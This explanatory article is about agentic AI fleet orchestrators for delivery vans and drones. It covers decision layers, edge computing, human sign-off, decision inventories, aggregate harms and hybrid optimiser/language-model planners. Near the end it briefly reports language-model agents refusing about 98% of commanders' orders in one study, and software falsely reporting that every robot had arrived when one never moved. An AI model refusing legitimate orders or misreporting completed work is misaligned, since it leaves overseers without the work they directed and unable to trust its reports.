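# Agentic AI at the edge in fleet operations: coordinating vehicles, drones and support infrastructure

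## What a fleet orchestrator is, and what "agentic" and "at the edge" add

A fleet orchestrator is software that assigns jobs and routes to many machines, such as vans and drones, and schedules when each one charges, lands, goes in for repair or stops. It sends orders to the machines and to the support infrastructure they depend on, such as chargers, landing pads, depots, gates, radio links and traffic signals. Parcel carriers, taxi firms and armed forces have long used dispatch software for parts of this work. Newer orchestrators are agentic, meaning they rely on AI agents that pursue a goal by working out their own next steps. They also run at the edge, meaning on computers in the vehicles or at the depot instead of in a distant data centre. They may issue some orders without asking a person.

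### Four layers of decision

Several programs control a driverless van at once, and they work at very different speeds.

| Layer | Time to decide | Example: a van | Example: a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control | Milliseconds | Corrects the steering angle | Changes rotor speed in a gust |
| Driving or flying | Seconds | Changes lane, gives way to a cyclist | Climbs over a crane |
| Fleet coordination | Seconds to minutes | Receives a new job, route or charger | Receives a landing slot, or an order to wait |
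| Planning | Hours | Charges overnight for the morning round | Goes in for a new battery on Thursday |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates. Road-vehicle engineers use a similar division, which the standards body SAE International set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Operational effort means split-second corrections to steering and braking, tactical effort means manoeuvring in traffic, and strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. SAE International gives no times for these, but *Agentic Edge AI*, by Numaan Huq and Roel Reyes of the security company Trend Micro, puts the control loops of autonomous vehicles at under 100 milliseconds.

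Fleet orchestration covers fleet coordination and planning for machines the operator already has, so it includes scheduling tomorrow's charging but not buying ten more vans. SAE International leaves strategic decisions out of its definition of the driving task because they belong to whoever uses the vehicle, but it adds that a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may automate timing, routes and the choice of destination. Most of an orchestrator's work is on SAE's separate list of "fleet operations", which includes checking that vehicles are ready, authorising trips, handling breakdowns and arranging repairs.

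An orchestrator does not steer the vehicles, but its decisions can still cause harm. If it sends twenty vans to a depot with four free chargers, vans may drive there without error and still end up waiting with flat batteries. If it gives a drone a job beyond its range, the drone cannot complete it safely, however well it flies. The safety records of individual vehicles are therefore only partial evidence that a fleet is safe.

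### The agent loop

The survey *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic AI by its goal-driven autonomy and its continuous loop of perception, reasoning and action. An agent observes, plans, acts through software tools, checks the result and repeats the process. A tool here is any function the agent may call, such as a route planner, a booking system for landing pads or the interface that accepts orders for a drone.

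In a hypothetical example, a van is carrying blood samples due at a hospital laboratory at 15:00. At 14:10 a burst water main closes the road ahead, and the estimated arrival slips to 15:25.

The agent first observes by reading the van's position, the closure notice, the battery levels of nearby drones and the bookings at the hospital's landing pad. Then it plans. A detour would bring the van in late, at 15:12, but the driver could hand the box to a drone in a lay-by and the drone could land at 14:50. The agent acts on this plan by booking the pad, assigning the drone and sending the van to the lay-by. When it checks the results, the pad booking has gone through and the van has turned off, but the drone has met a headwind and no longer has enough charge to make the trip with a safe reserve. The agent plans again, finds another drone that can arrive at 14:56, and moves the booking. It keeps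 checking until the laboratory scans the box, or until it runs out of options and passes the problem to a person.

Dispatch software with fixed rules would handle the same delay differently. It might, for example, assign the nearest free van whenever a delivery will be more than 15 minutes late. If that van is stuck behind the same closure, the software has no further step. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* likens older military mission software of this sort to elaborate if-then-else flowcharts. An even simpler system just shows the dispatcher an alert, such as a red line on her screen, and nothing changes until she reads it and acts. If she is on the phone for ten minutes, it will be too late for the 14:50 landing.

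A fixed rule or the dispatcher can still be a better choice than the agent. A fixed rule does the same thing each time, so a tester can work through its cases. The dispatcher may know things that aren't in any database, such as that the laboratory will accept samples until four. In their comparison of agent types, Zhang and colleagues criticise rule-based agents for failing to adapt, but they also say that agentic systems cost more, are fragile while running and are difficult to keep within safety policy.

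The two also overlap. An optimiser, a program that finds the lowest-cost plan meeting stated mathematical constraints, can run again every minute on new data, so a fleet it controls also observes and replans. But an engineer fixes the optimiser's sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses which tool to call next based on what the last one returned. In recent systems, that choice is usually made by a language model, an AI model trained on text that can turn a plain-language goal into a plan and software commands.

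Definitions also differ on whether an agentic system must improve itself. Huq and Reyes cite Trend Micro's earlier view that a truly agentic system must do so, then later in the same article treat continual self-improvement as useful but optional. Treating it as optional makes more sense for fleets, because an orchestrator that changes its own behaviour after testing is no longer quite the system that passed the tests.

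### Why operators want it at the edge

The edge means computers on or near the machines, such as those in a van or drone, or a server at the depot. The cloud, by contrast, is a remote data centre that the fleet reaches over a network. Operators give four main reasons for preferring the edge, and how much each one matters depends on the layer.

Delay is the most common argument for computing at the edge. Huq and Reyes argue that for safety-critical decisions, even a few hundred milliseconds of delay to and from the cloud is unacceptable. They are right about braking, since a van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. But choosing a charger can take several seconds without harm, so ordinary network delay hardly matters for fleet coordination. Huq and Reyes themselves place fleet coordination in the cloud, as a service that helps the devices but that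 the devices should not depend on.

Lost connections are a better reason to run the orchestrator at the edge. A van in an underground car park or a drone behind a hill may have no connection for minutes, and a storm can bring down a mobile network just when a utility's repair fleet is busiest. If the orchestrator is in a data centre, the depot then has vehicles that can drive but nothing to assign them work. A depot server can keep assigning work over local radio. The server is still a single point of failure, which Zhang and colleagues object to in centralised systems, but fewer machines go down when it fails.

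Data volume is another reason to process data at the edge. Fifty vans, each sending four camera streams at 5 megabits per second, would fill a one-gigabit-per-second link. This reason is strong when the orchestrator needs images, for instance to check whether a landing pad is clear, but weak when it needs only position, battery level and job status, which add up to very little data.

Finally, processing images in the vehicle helps protect privacy. Those cameras record streets, front doors, customers and depot staff. If the vehicle sends on only the result, such as "pad clear" or "gate blocked", most of what they record is not shared.

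However, edge devices have limited memory, processing power and energy, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and the most capable language models do not fit on them. An operator who moves the agent to the edge usually has to accept a smaller model or split the work between sites.

### Sign-off, supervision and fallback

Sign-off means that a person must approve an order before it takes effect. Under supervision without sign-off, the order takes effect at once, and a person watches and can override it. Huq and Reyes describe the same two arrangements in defence and law enforcement, and call them "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

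Commercial drone delivery is an example of supervision. At Dexa, an American company that delivers groceries and meals, a pilot loads the mission and then watches a screen while the drone flies itself, according to TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain*. The drone does not wait for the pilot to approve each manoeuvre, but if it has a problem, the pilot can order it to land, go to a safe zone or open its parachute. The difference from sign-off matters because an inattentive supervisor lets a bad order through, whereas a missing approver leaves a job undone.

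A fallback is what a machine does when its plan, its computer or its link fails. SAE International uses the word more narrowly, for the response when a fault prevents the automated system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. In fleet work, the term must also cover a lost link with the orchestrator. A van that loses this link can still drive but gets no new orders, so a reasonable fallback might be to finish its current delivery and return to the depot.

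The minimal risk condition is the stable state a machine should reach when it cannot continue. For a road vehicle, SAE International defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder or back at the depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. If the driving computer fails, the vehicle may have a separate function that brakes it to a halt wherever it is, but SAE International does not count that as reaching a minimal risk condition.

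A drone can't stop and wait in the air for long because hovering drains its battery. Its stable state is on the ground, at a site someone has chosen beforehand. A definition written for a single vehicle also doesn't cover common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables many machines at once. One van stopped in its lane is a nuisance, but if a server failure stopped forty vans at the same moment, they could close a district to ambulances.

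The terminology is still changing. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous. The drafting record at GlobalAutoRegs for the new United Nations regulation on automated driving includes a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A standards reseller also lists a September 2026 edition of SAE International's taxonomy. Anyone writing a contract or safety case should therefore check which wording applies.

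### How things stand in late 2026

Rules for individual vehicles have advanced quickly. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road (UN News, 2026). A mandatory Chinese standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027 sets requirements for when and how a vehicle carries out a minimum-risk strategy (Global Times, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*). Both sets of rules apply chiefly to manufacturers of the vehicle or its driving system, and they give much less guidance to developers of the software that dispatches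 the vehicles.

Commercial products so far handle only parts of orchestration. Companies sell dispatch agents that plan routes and driver rosters, such as the one in Maritime Logistics Professional's *FarEye Launches PILOT Agentic AI Dispatcher* (2026). Waymo runs driverless taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area and leases railway parking there to stage them (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News*). The industry's AVSC (2026) has published training guidance for remote assistants, who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path but do not steer it. Fleets that mix vehicles and drones under one agent appear mostly in military demonstrations. The American start-up Scout AI (2026) filmed its agent directing a ground vehicle and several drones after a commander had approved the plan, but the company expected to need at least another year before deployment, according to Jacobs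 in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Since January the Pentagon has run a contest for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, and its results were still not public on 19 November (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Much of the civilian work on agents that coordinate drones exists only in simulation, including a simulation of drones at a wildfire. In December, Sutherland (2026), in *The Future of Fleet Innovation Requires Three Innovations to Merge*, still described the combination of drones, AI and utility trucks as something to come. Suppliers and researchers apply "agentic" to products on sale, filmed tests and computer models alike, and Huq and Reyes caution that some systems do not deserve the label. A buyer will learn more by asking which orders the software has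 issued to real machines without a person's approval, and what happened when one of them failed.

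## Listing the decisions and what each could cost

Before an operator can decide which orders an agent may issue alone, someone has to list the orders in a decision inventory. This is a table with one row for each kind of order the fleet orchestrator can send, and each row includes a judgement of how serious the consequences of a wrong order could be. If an order is missing from the inventory, nobody will have set a limit on it or chosen who approves it.

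### Drawing up the list

Engineers can start by listing every function an agent may call, such as "assign job", "open gate" or "send text message", even though they can't list every plan it might make. They should look closely at functions with broad names. One called "update vehicle status" may let the agent make two very different decisions, taking a van out of service and putting it back.

The list should also include the decisions made in the dispatch room. Someone should sit with the dispatchers through a day shift, a night shift and, if possible, a day when things go badly, and write down every decision they make. Some of these decisions will match no function in the software. For example, a dispatcher may hold a van back for ten minutes because she knows a school is about to let out. If an agent takes over her job, that decision will be lost unless someone has written it down.

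Each row needs to include the circumstances as well as the instruction. "Reroute a van" is too broad, because rerouting an empty van and rerouting one full of blood samples can have very different consequences. The list should also include waiting, because a drone uses up charge if it hovers while the agent compares landing pads.

### An example fleet

To keep the arithmetic concrete, this section uses made-up figures for an invented fleet that delivers parcels and medical samples in a medium-sized city. The fleet has 40 driverless vans and 12 drones, with three supervisors on shift. Its two depots are the same size. Each has one edge server, ten chargers and two landing pads, and normally houses 20 vans and six drones.

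### Four questions for each decision

The time available for a decision runs from when the problem shows up in the data to the last moment when an order would still help. If a van is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour and its last turn-off before a closed road is 500 metres ahead, the agent has one minute. Some decisions allow much less time. In Truck News' *Motive bets on AI to solve fleets’ data-rich, time-poor challenge*, Amish Babu, chief technology officer of the American fleet-software company Motive, gives the example of a driver whose eyes have been closed for ten seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a truck covers about 280 metres in that time.

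The list should state whether each decision can be undone, by what deadline, and what reversing it would take. Cancelling an order is often easy, but reversing its effect may not be. For example, an agent can cancel a drone launch until the drone leaves the pad, but after that it can only choose where the drone lands.

The people exposed to harm are all those who could be hurt or lose something if the order is wrong, including people who have no dealings with the fleet. Unlike a loader in the depot, a child on a side street has had no safety training and doesn't know that vans move there.

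The count of machines an order affects should include those that have to change their plans as a result, as well as those that receive the order. For example, closing one landing pad may force six drones to go elsewhere, even though no drone receives an order.

None of the four covers how likely a mistake is, because nobody knows that for a new agent, and a guess would make the inventory look more exact than it is.

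### The decisions, group by group

Assigning jobs is usually the most frequent decision and the one where mistakes do the least harm. If the agent gives a parcel to a van that is already full, another van can collect it an hour later. But the harm depends on the load, and if a van carrying medical samples arrives after the laboratory has closed, a patient may wait another day for a diagnosis.

Routing shifts traffic, and some risk, from one street to another. A detour past a primary school at half past three exposes different people than the same detour would at noon. Rerouting a single van has a small effect, and the agent can normally correct the route at the next junction.

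Delaying a van's charging does not affect the morning rounds until the spare charger time runs out. Suppose each van in the example fleet needs four hours on a charger between 20:00 and 06:00. A depot has 20 vans and ten chargers, so each charger must serve two vans in turn, which takes eight of the ten hours. The agent can start the first van as late as 22:00 and still give both vans their four hours. If it waits until 23:00, the second van on that charger starts its morning round an hour short of charge. By 05:00 the agent can no longer make up the lost hour, so it must send a van out with less charge, send it out late or cut its round.

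Launching a drone puts people under its route at risk without their consent, and commits the fleet to finding it somewhere to land. The fleet can usually delay a launch by a few minutes, but not a decision to divert a drone in flight.

Vehicles in a depot move at walking pace, but people work on foot among them. An order to open a gate or release a row of vans may set a machine moving behind a loader's back. Waiting ten seconds does almost no harm, so a wrong "go" is much worse than a wrong "wait", and the inventory should list the two errors separately.

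Maintenance decisions also carry unequal risks. If the agent withdraws a roadworthy van, the fleet loses a few jobs until a technician has checked it, but returning a van with faulty brakes to service endangers other road users, and the mistake may not be discovered until there is a crash. Listing both decisions in a single row called "change maintenance status" would hide this difference.

Some requests go to outside bodies. For example, the agent might ask a road authority to reserve a loading bay, or an air traffic service for permission to fly near an airport. These requests don't move any machines, but other people will rely on the details in them, such as a drone's weight or the time of a flight. Withdrawing a mistaken request may not be enough, since a road crew might already have put out cones. The list also needs a separate row for what the agent does if it gets no answer, because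 otherwise the agent may treat silence as permission.

Messages to drivers and customers are easy to overlook for the same reason. The agent can correct a wrong message but can't unsend it. It can also cause harm by contacting the wrong person or choosing a bad time, for instance by phoning a driver who is asleep between shifts. For these messages, it makes more sense to count recipients than machines.

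Finally, "stop" covers several orders: give out no new jobs, return to the depot, pull over at the next safe place, or halt at once. Each order needs separate rows for one machine, one depot and the whole fleet. A fleet-wide halt should not get a low score just because it sounds cautious, since stopped machines can be a hazard themselves.

Scores for eleven decisions in the example fleet might look like this.

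| Decision | Time to decide | Can it be undone? | Who is exposed | Machines touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a parcel to an idle van | Minutes | Yes, easily until loading | The customer | 1 |
| Reroute one van round a closure | About a minute | Usually, at the next junction | People on the new street | 1 |
| Delay a van's overnight charge | Hours | Yes, until 22:00 | The next morning's customers | 2 |
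| Launch a drone | Minutes | No, only by landing it | People under the route | 1, plus any that need its pad |
| Divert a drone in flight | Seconds | Only while its reserve lasts | People under the route and at the new pad | 1, plus drones due at that pad |
| Release a row of vans from a depot | Minutes | Yes, but perhaps too late for someone in the way | Loaders and technicians | Up to 20 |
| Withdraw a van after a fault code | Minutes | Yes, after an inspection | Customers | 1, plus vans that take its jobs |
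| Return a repaired van to service | Hours | Only if someone spots the fault in time | Other road users | 1 |
| Ask a road authority to reserve a loading bay | Days | Yes, until the authority acts | Other road users | Several |
| Text customers a new arrival time | Minutes | No, only by a correction | Up to several hundred recipients | 0 |
| Halt every machine at once | Seconds | Slowly, one machine at a time | Anyone near or waiting for a machine | 52 |

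Converting the answers to points and adding them up would mislead. Suppose each answer gets one to three points, with three the worst. Launching a drone over a playground might score two for time, three for undoing, three for exposure and one for the number of machines. Texting a wrong arrival time to 300 customers might score two, three, one and three, counting recipients as machines. Both total nine, but only the drone launch could injure a child. The operator should therefore keep the four answers in separate columns when deciding who must approve each decision.

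### What dispatch agents already do unasked

Commercial agents already make decisions in several of these groups, mostly in fleets with human drivers. Motive launched Agents in October 2026. The product can contact drivers, open maintenance work orders and mark vehicles out of service, according to FleetOwner's *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime* (2026). Each fleet defines the conditions and responses in advance. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Motive Adds AI Agents for Fleet Operations* (2026) reports that two-way voice conversations should follow later in the year.

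A product page from Motive mentions a less obvious order, which is to switch off cameras inside restricted areas. This protects privacy, but if someone has drawn the boundary wrongly, the fleet loses footage that it might need after a crash. Nobody can recover that footage, so the order scores as badly as a drone launch on reversibility.

Despite its name, Agents works more like fixed-rule dispatch software than like an agent. FreightWaves' *Motive unveils integrated AI Stack at Vision 26* described what seems to be the same feature, then called Automations, as an "if this, then that" engine, and Work Truck's *Motive Automations Explained* (2026) describes the same logic. Because each rule specifies an action, the operator can list the software's orders fairly easily by reading the rules. This will become harder if customers start giving the software goals in plain language, which FleetOwner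 expects early next year. Motive's product page says that customers can already set up Agents in natural language, though that may mean describing a rule rather than stating a goal.

The list of actions also changes over time. Motive's help page *Agents*, which describes a rollout that began on 30 April 2026, lists only notifications and training assignments as supported actions. It omits work orders and out-of-service marks, which Motive most likely added later. A fleet that based its inventory on this page would have no row for taking a truck off the road, so the operator should ask for the current list of functions at every update.

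PILOT, which the delivery-software company FarEye launched in April 2026, covers more of a dispatcher's day. According to FarEye's *The AI dispatcher that runs the last mile*, its 11 agents share the work of checking the next day's deliveries for errors, correcting addresses, booking slots with customers, planning routes, filling gaps in the driver roster, watching for speeding and harsh braking, and auditing proof of delivery. PILOT makes routine decisions alone, while people approve "high-risk exceptions". The page doesn't define "high-risk", so the buyer has to define it.

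An inventory of decisions needs more rows than FarEye's 11 functions, because each function includes several decisions. To fill a gap in the roster, PILOT phones drivers one by one, accepts a driver's agreement and assigns the route. Those are three decisions, and a mistake in each affects someone different. The customer-scheduling function has presets that run from "casual to aggressive", so one setting may determine how often hundreds of people get a call.

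The company's own accounts also differ on what PILOT does by itself. The product page says PILOT reschedules automatically when a driver doesn't turn up and can't be reached, but an article by FarEye says it "recommends rescheduling or rescue routing". These would score differently on all four questions, because a recommendation is advice rather than an order. It is also unclear whether PILOT releases payments to carriers, since the product page lists this among its functions but the article says the finance agent is still in development.

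Samsara, a competitor of Motive, sells agents for driver support, reporting and early warnings that a driver may exceed the legal limit on working hours, according to FleetOwner's *Samsara launches AI agent platform to automate fleet operations* (2026). Most of these agents belong in the contact group. The warning about working hours is still worth a row, because a driver who gets no warning may assume he has time left.

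All the performance figures for these products come from the sellers, and FarEye's are inconsistent. The launch notice in Maritime Logistics Professional gives a 95% reduction in dispatcher hours, while the product page gives 80%. It also describes ten hours of work falling to about 60 minutes, a 90% cut. These may be different measures, but FarEye doesn't explain how it calculated them. The product page links a 17.5% lower cost per delivery to an unnamed furniture retailer that had also moved from outsourced to managed delivery, so the software may not account for the whole saving. FarEye's article links the same 17.5% to Blue Dart, Maersk and Tractor Supply.

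Motive claims that decisions can happen up to ten times faster, and Samsara says use of its agents has risen sevenfold since June. These figures also come from the companies themselves, and neither shows how often the agents were right. The analyst firm ABI Research warns that false alerts create noise and put users off, while missed events can undermine the whole workflow. Its warning doesn't measure how often either happens, and ABI isn't entirely independent of Motive, which quotes one of its directors in a press release. The most useful figures for an inventory of decisions would come from outside the company and show how many orders of each kind an agent issued in a month, how many a person had to reverse, and how many came too late to reverse.

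### When harmless orders add up

Scoring orders one at a time misses the harm that many vehicles can cause together, as driverless taxi fleets already have. In May 2026, a resident of a dead-end street in north-west Atlanta told WSB-TV that about 50 Waymo cars had come through between six and seven one morning. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) describes footage of several cars circling at the end of the street and driving back out. *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the cars also caused a backup on one street. *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (OECD, 2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions near-misses with pets and says that the company intervened to correct the routing.

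According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, Waymo said its cars wait in certain busy areas to respond quickly to demand. Sending one empty car to wait near likely customers would score low on every question in the inventory, but fifty such orders in an hour filled a residential street.

Similar cases had happened before. In November 2025, a man in Palo Alto, California, counted about 50 Waymo passes outside his house in roughly an hour, sometimes in groups of seven or eight (Mountain View Voice, 2025). InsideEVs' *Onslaught Of Puzzled Waymo Cars Upsets San Francisco Neighborhood* describes the same trouble on a dead-end street in 2021. Residents made the counts in Atlanta and Palo Alto, and they may have counted a car twice if it turned round and came back. Waymo's dispatch software may also work quite differently from an agent built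 on a language model, but the same problem can arise with any program that evaluates each order separately.

Suppose a main road closes and 20 vans from the example fleet need a detour. The shortest detour follows a narrow lane and adds two minutes, while a wider road adds four. The agent works out the best route for each van as if the lane were empty, so it sends all 20 down the lane, where they arrive 15 seconds apart. Because of parked cars, the lane can take only one van every 30 seconds. Each van waits 15 seconds longer than the one before, and the last waits 4 minutes 45 seconds. The tenth van and all those after it would have been quicker on the wider road. When the last van arrives, ten are waiting in line, and an ambulance behind them can't get through.

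This is harder to spot with two depots. If ten of the vans belong to each depot and each edge server counts only its own depot's vans, neither counts more than ten in the lane. The servers have to share a count, or one has to keep it for both.

Drones can have the same problem with landing pads. Suppose six drones leave one depot for nearby addresses, each with enough charge for its trip and eight minutes of hovering, so every launch passes its energy check. All six return at the same time, but the depot has only two pads, and each landing occupies a pad for five minutes. The first pair lands immediately and the second pair after five minutes. The third pair would have to hover for ten minutes, two more than their batteries allow.

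A maintenance rule can have this effect without any shared street or pad. An operator might tell the agent to withdraw any van that reports a certain fault code. If a faulty software update then makes 30 vans report that code at five in the morning, the agent withdraws three-quarters of the vans, though each order looks sensible on its own. It may be some time before anyone notices at that hour, because an agent can take a wrong action unwatched as easily as a right one. In Truck News' *Motive Vision, Part 2*, Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, presents it as a benefit of automation that the right action happens "whether or not anyone is watching".

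An inventory can catch such cases if the people compiling it consider, for every row, what would happen if the agent gave the same order 20 times in ten minutes. If the result would differ from that of a single order, the batch needs its own row. That row should name what runs short, such as a street, a pad, a charger or the attention of three supervisors, and give the number at which the batch scores replace the single-order ones. In the lane, that number is nine vans. The count also has to cover longer periods, because fifty cars in an hour is only about eight every ten minutes, and a ten-minute limit of nine might never have flagged the Atlanta street.

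## Choosing how the system plans: optimiser, language model or both

Once the orders are listed, the operator has to decide what kind of program will choose among them. An optimiser can prove that its plan is the cheapest available, but only if someone has already expressed the problem in numbers. Several recent designs therefore combine it with a language model, which can read a driver's message but can't prove that its plan is good.

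### The assignment problem

The simplest form of the task is the assignment problem, in which each vehicle takes one job and each job gets one vehicle. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending vehicle i to job j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if vehicle i takes job j and 0 if it doesn't. The optimiser looks for the plan that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every vehicle i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every job j.

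Suppose three vans have the following driving times, in minutes.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Van 2 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Van 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A dispatcher in a hurry might keep choosing the shortest trip left. She would send van 1 to job A (4 minutes), van 3 to job B (9) and van 2 to job C (11), a total of 24 minutes. The best plan sends van 1 to job B (6), van 2 to job A (5) and van 3 to job C (10), a total of 21. It gives job A to van 2, even though van 1 could get there sooner, because van 2 has no other short trip.

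With three vans and three jobs, there are only six plans, which can be checked by hand. With 20 of each, there are about 2.4 billion billion, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 77 years. Optimisers avoid this search by finding a total driving time that no plan can beat. In the example, an optimiser could give vans 1, 2 and 3 the values 0, 1 and 3, and jobs A, B and C the values 4, 6 and 7. Every driving time in the table is at least its van's value plus its job's value. A full plan uses each van and each job once, so its total must be at least 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 21 minutes. The plan above takes 21 minutes, so no better one exists.

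Real fleets also have deadlines, charging times and jobs that must wait for other jobs. Engineers often express these as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and every cost and limit is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Such problems can take far longer to solve, so engineers usually set a time limit. *FLEET* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) gave its optimiser up to 120 seconds and let it stop early once its plan was provably within 1% of the best possible. If time ran out, the system used the best plan found so far. Two minutes is acceptable for planning overnight charging, but too long for rerouting a van that will pass its last turn-off in one minute.

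An optimiser's proof that a plan is best holds only for the numbers it was given. Suppose van 2's route to job A runs through a site's north gate, and the site manager texts, "North gate shut till 4, go round the back." The trip now takes 20 minutes instead of 5. The optimiser can't read the text, so it still picks the 21-minute plan, which will now take 36 minutes. If someone corrects the table, the best plan becomes the 24-minute one that the hurried dispatcher found.

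### What a language model adds, and how it errs

A language model can extract from the manager's text which gate is closed and until when. It can also break a broad instruction into separate jobs and judge which machine suits each one, even if nobody has written a rule for the case. This saves engineers from predicting every phrase a driver or customer might use.

The model can misread the same text, though, and its wrong plans are often well formed. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, had language models write plans for a fleet of robots. They tried 44 commands five times each, and a program checked each plan's structure and some of the command's requirements. Five models running on the researchers' own 16-gigabyte graphics card had pass rates between 70.0% and 87.3%, while four models on hosted services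 had pass rates between 89.5% and 93.2%.

Even a plan that passed could be wrong. For one command, the program checked that the plan named the right robots and gave them different destinations, but not that these were the destinations requested. Pass rates varied a lot with the setup. A local model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size) passed 87.3% of the time when it could answer freely, but 19.1% when the software required a fixed format. A smaller local model did better with the fixed format. An operator should therefore test the exact combination of model, format and computer that the fleet will use.

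Tuzov and colleagues also ran missions with 20 simulated robots. In three of 13 runs planned by a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to collect cargo already assigned to another. In a separate test, someone asked for a column, but the model planned a side-by-side formation. The format check accepted the plan, and the robots formed the wrong shape. In another test, the software reported that all robots had arrived when one had never left its starting position. A revised plan had dropped that robot from the list. The false report came from the path-planning software, so a better language model wouldn't have prevented it.

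A model might also refuse an order. Defense One (2026) mentions a paper in which agents based on well-known language models rejected about 98% of military commanders' orders. Refusals should be rarer for parcel deliveries, but if one happens, the software needs to mark the job as unassigned and alert someone.

### The hybrid, step by step

In a hybrid planner, the language model interprets the request and the optimiser chooses the plan. Such a planner could handle the gate message as follows.

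The language model first fills in a short form stating that the north gate is closed to all vans from now until 16:00. It keeps the original text with the form so that a person can compare them later. If the site has two north gates, the model should prompt the manager to specify which one. An ordinary route planner estimates the new driving time because it can do so more reliably than the language model. It recalculates the affected trips and changes van 2's time to job A from 5 minutes to 20.

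The optimiser then solves the assignment problem with the new table and returns the 24-minute plan. Sometimes no plan meets every requirement, for instance because a delivery can't arrive by its deadline. The operator should decide in advance which requirements can be relaxed. Otherwise the language model might drop a battery reserve to meet a delivery deadline, just because that makes the problem solvable.

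Next, a separate program checks the plan before any order goes out. It confirms that every job has one van, that no route uses the closed gate and that each van has enough charge. This program should use fixed rules rather than another language model. Tuzov and colleagues used such a rule to remove duplicate pickups. They also recommend reporting separately which robots the person requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived, so that a missing robot is easy to spot.

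Finally, the orders go to the vans, and the orchestrator checks whether each van follows them. If one doesn't, or if another message arrives, the process starts again.

The separate check can still miss a misreading. If the manager writes that the north gate is closed but the language model records the south gate instead, the optimiser will plan around the wrong closure. The plan will pass the check because no route uses the south gate, and Van 2 will drive to the north gate and find it shut. To catch this error, the system needs a second source, such as a sensor on the gate, or a person who compares the form with the manager's text.

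A more ambitious approach has the language model write the optimisation problem itself. *M³P-R1* (2026) applies this to robot motion. Training rewarded the model for code that ran, a problem the solver could satisfy and movements that completed the task. This approach can handle situations that a fixed form doesn't cover, but it also gives the model more ways to make a mistake. The model might leave out the battery limit, for example, and the solver could then produce a plan that meets every stated constraint but uses a van without enough charge. For a fleet whose decisions mostly fit a few known types, a fixed form is easier to check.

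Many decisions don't need the language model. Battery levels, van positions and charger bookings already arrive as numbers and can go straight to the optimiser. Leaving the model out of these decisions makes them faster and removes one source of error.

### How the planners compare in experiments

Rivera and colleagues tested a hybrid called FLEET on simulated household tasks, such as taking all the glasses from a bedroom to the kitchen and washing them. A language model listed the subtasks, their durations and their order, and scored how well each robot suited each subtask. An optimiser then scheduled the subtasks, mainly to finish them all as early as possible. The table gives the share of tasks that teams of two robots completed.

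| Planner | Tasks in any order | Robots with different abilities | Tasks in a set order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEET: optimiser with suitability scores | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| FLEET with an auction instead of the optimiser | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FLEET without suitability scores | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| SMART-LLM: one language model plans for the team | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
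| PARTNR baseline: decentralised language-model planning | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

In the auction, robots bid for each task according to its cost to them. The auction did worse than the optimiser when the order of tasks mattered, but otherwise did as well. The suitability scores mattered most when the robots had different abilities. Without the scores, the optimiser had no good information about which robot could do what, and success fell from 0.67 to 0.27. Vans and drones also have different abilities, but an operator can enter facts such as range and payload directly instead of having a model guess them.

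The hybrid's lead over the central language-model planner is only 0.02, and Rivera and colleagues give no margin of error. SMART-LLM did slightly better than the hybrid on tasks with a set order, which is where an optimiser should help most. One possible reason is that the optimiser can enforce an order only if the language model has written it down. Every version used a language model because every task began as a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how an optimiser alone would do on a problem already in numbers. The scores are also averages over GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, which were well behind the best models by late 2026, so newer models may fail less often than four times in ten.

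The team also tried FLEET on two real four-legged robots, one with a thermal camera and the other with an ordinary camera. Each robot had to inspect a bucket of ice and a heat pad under a traffic cone, but only one robot could be at each spot at a time. The researchers say that the schedule kept the robots further apart and reduced waiting, but they give no figures. The trial is closer to fleet work than the glass-washing task, though a person could schedule two robots and two spots by hand.

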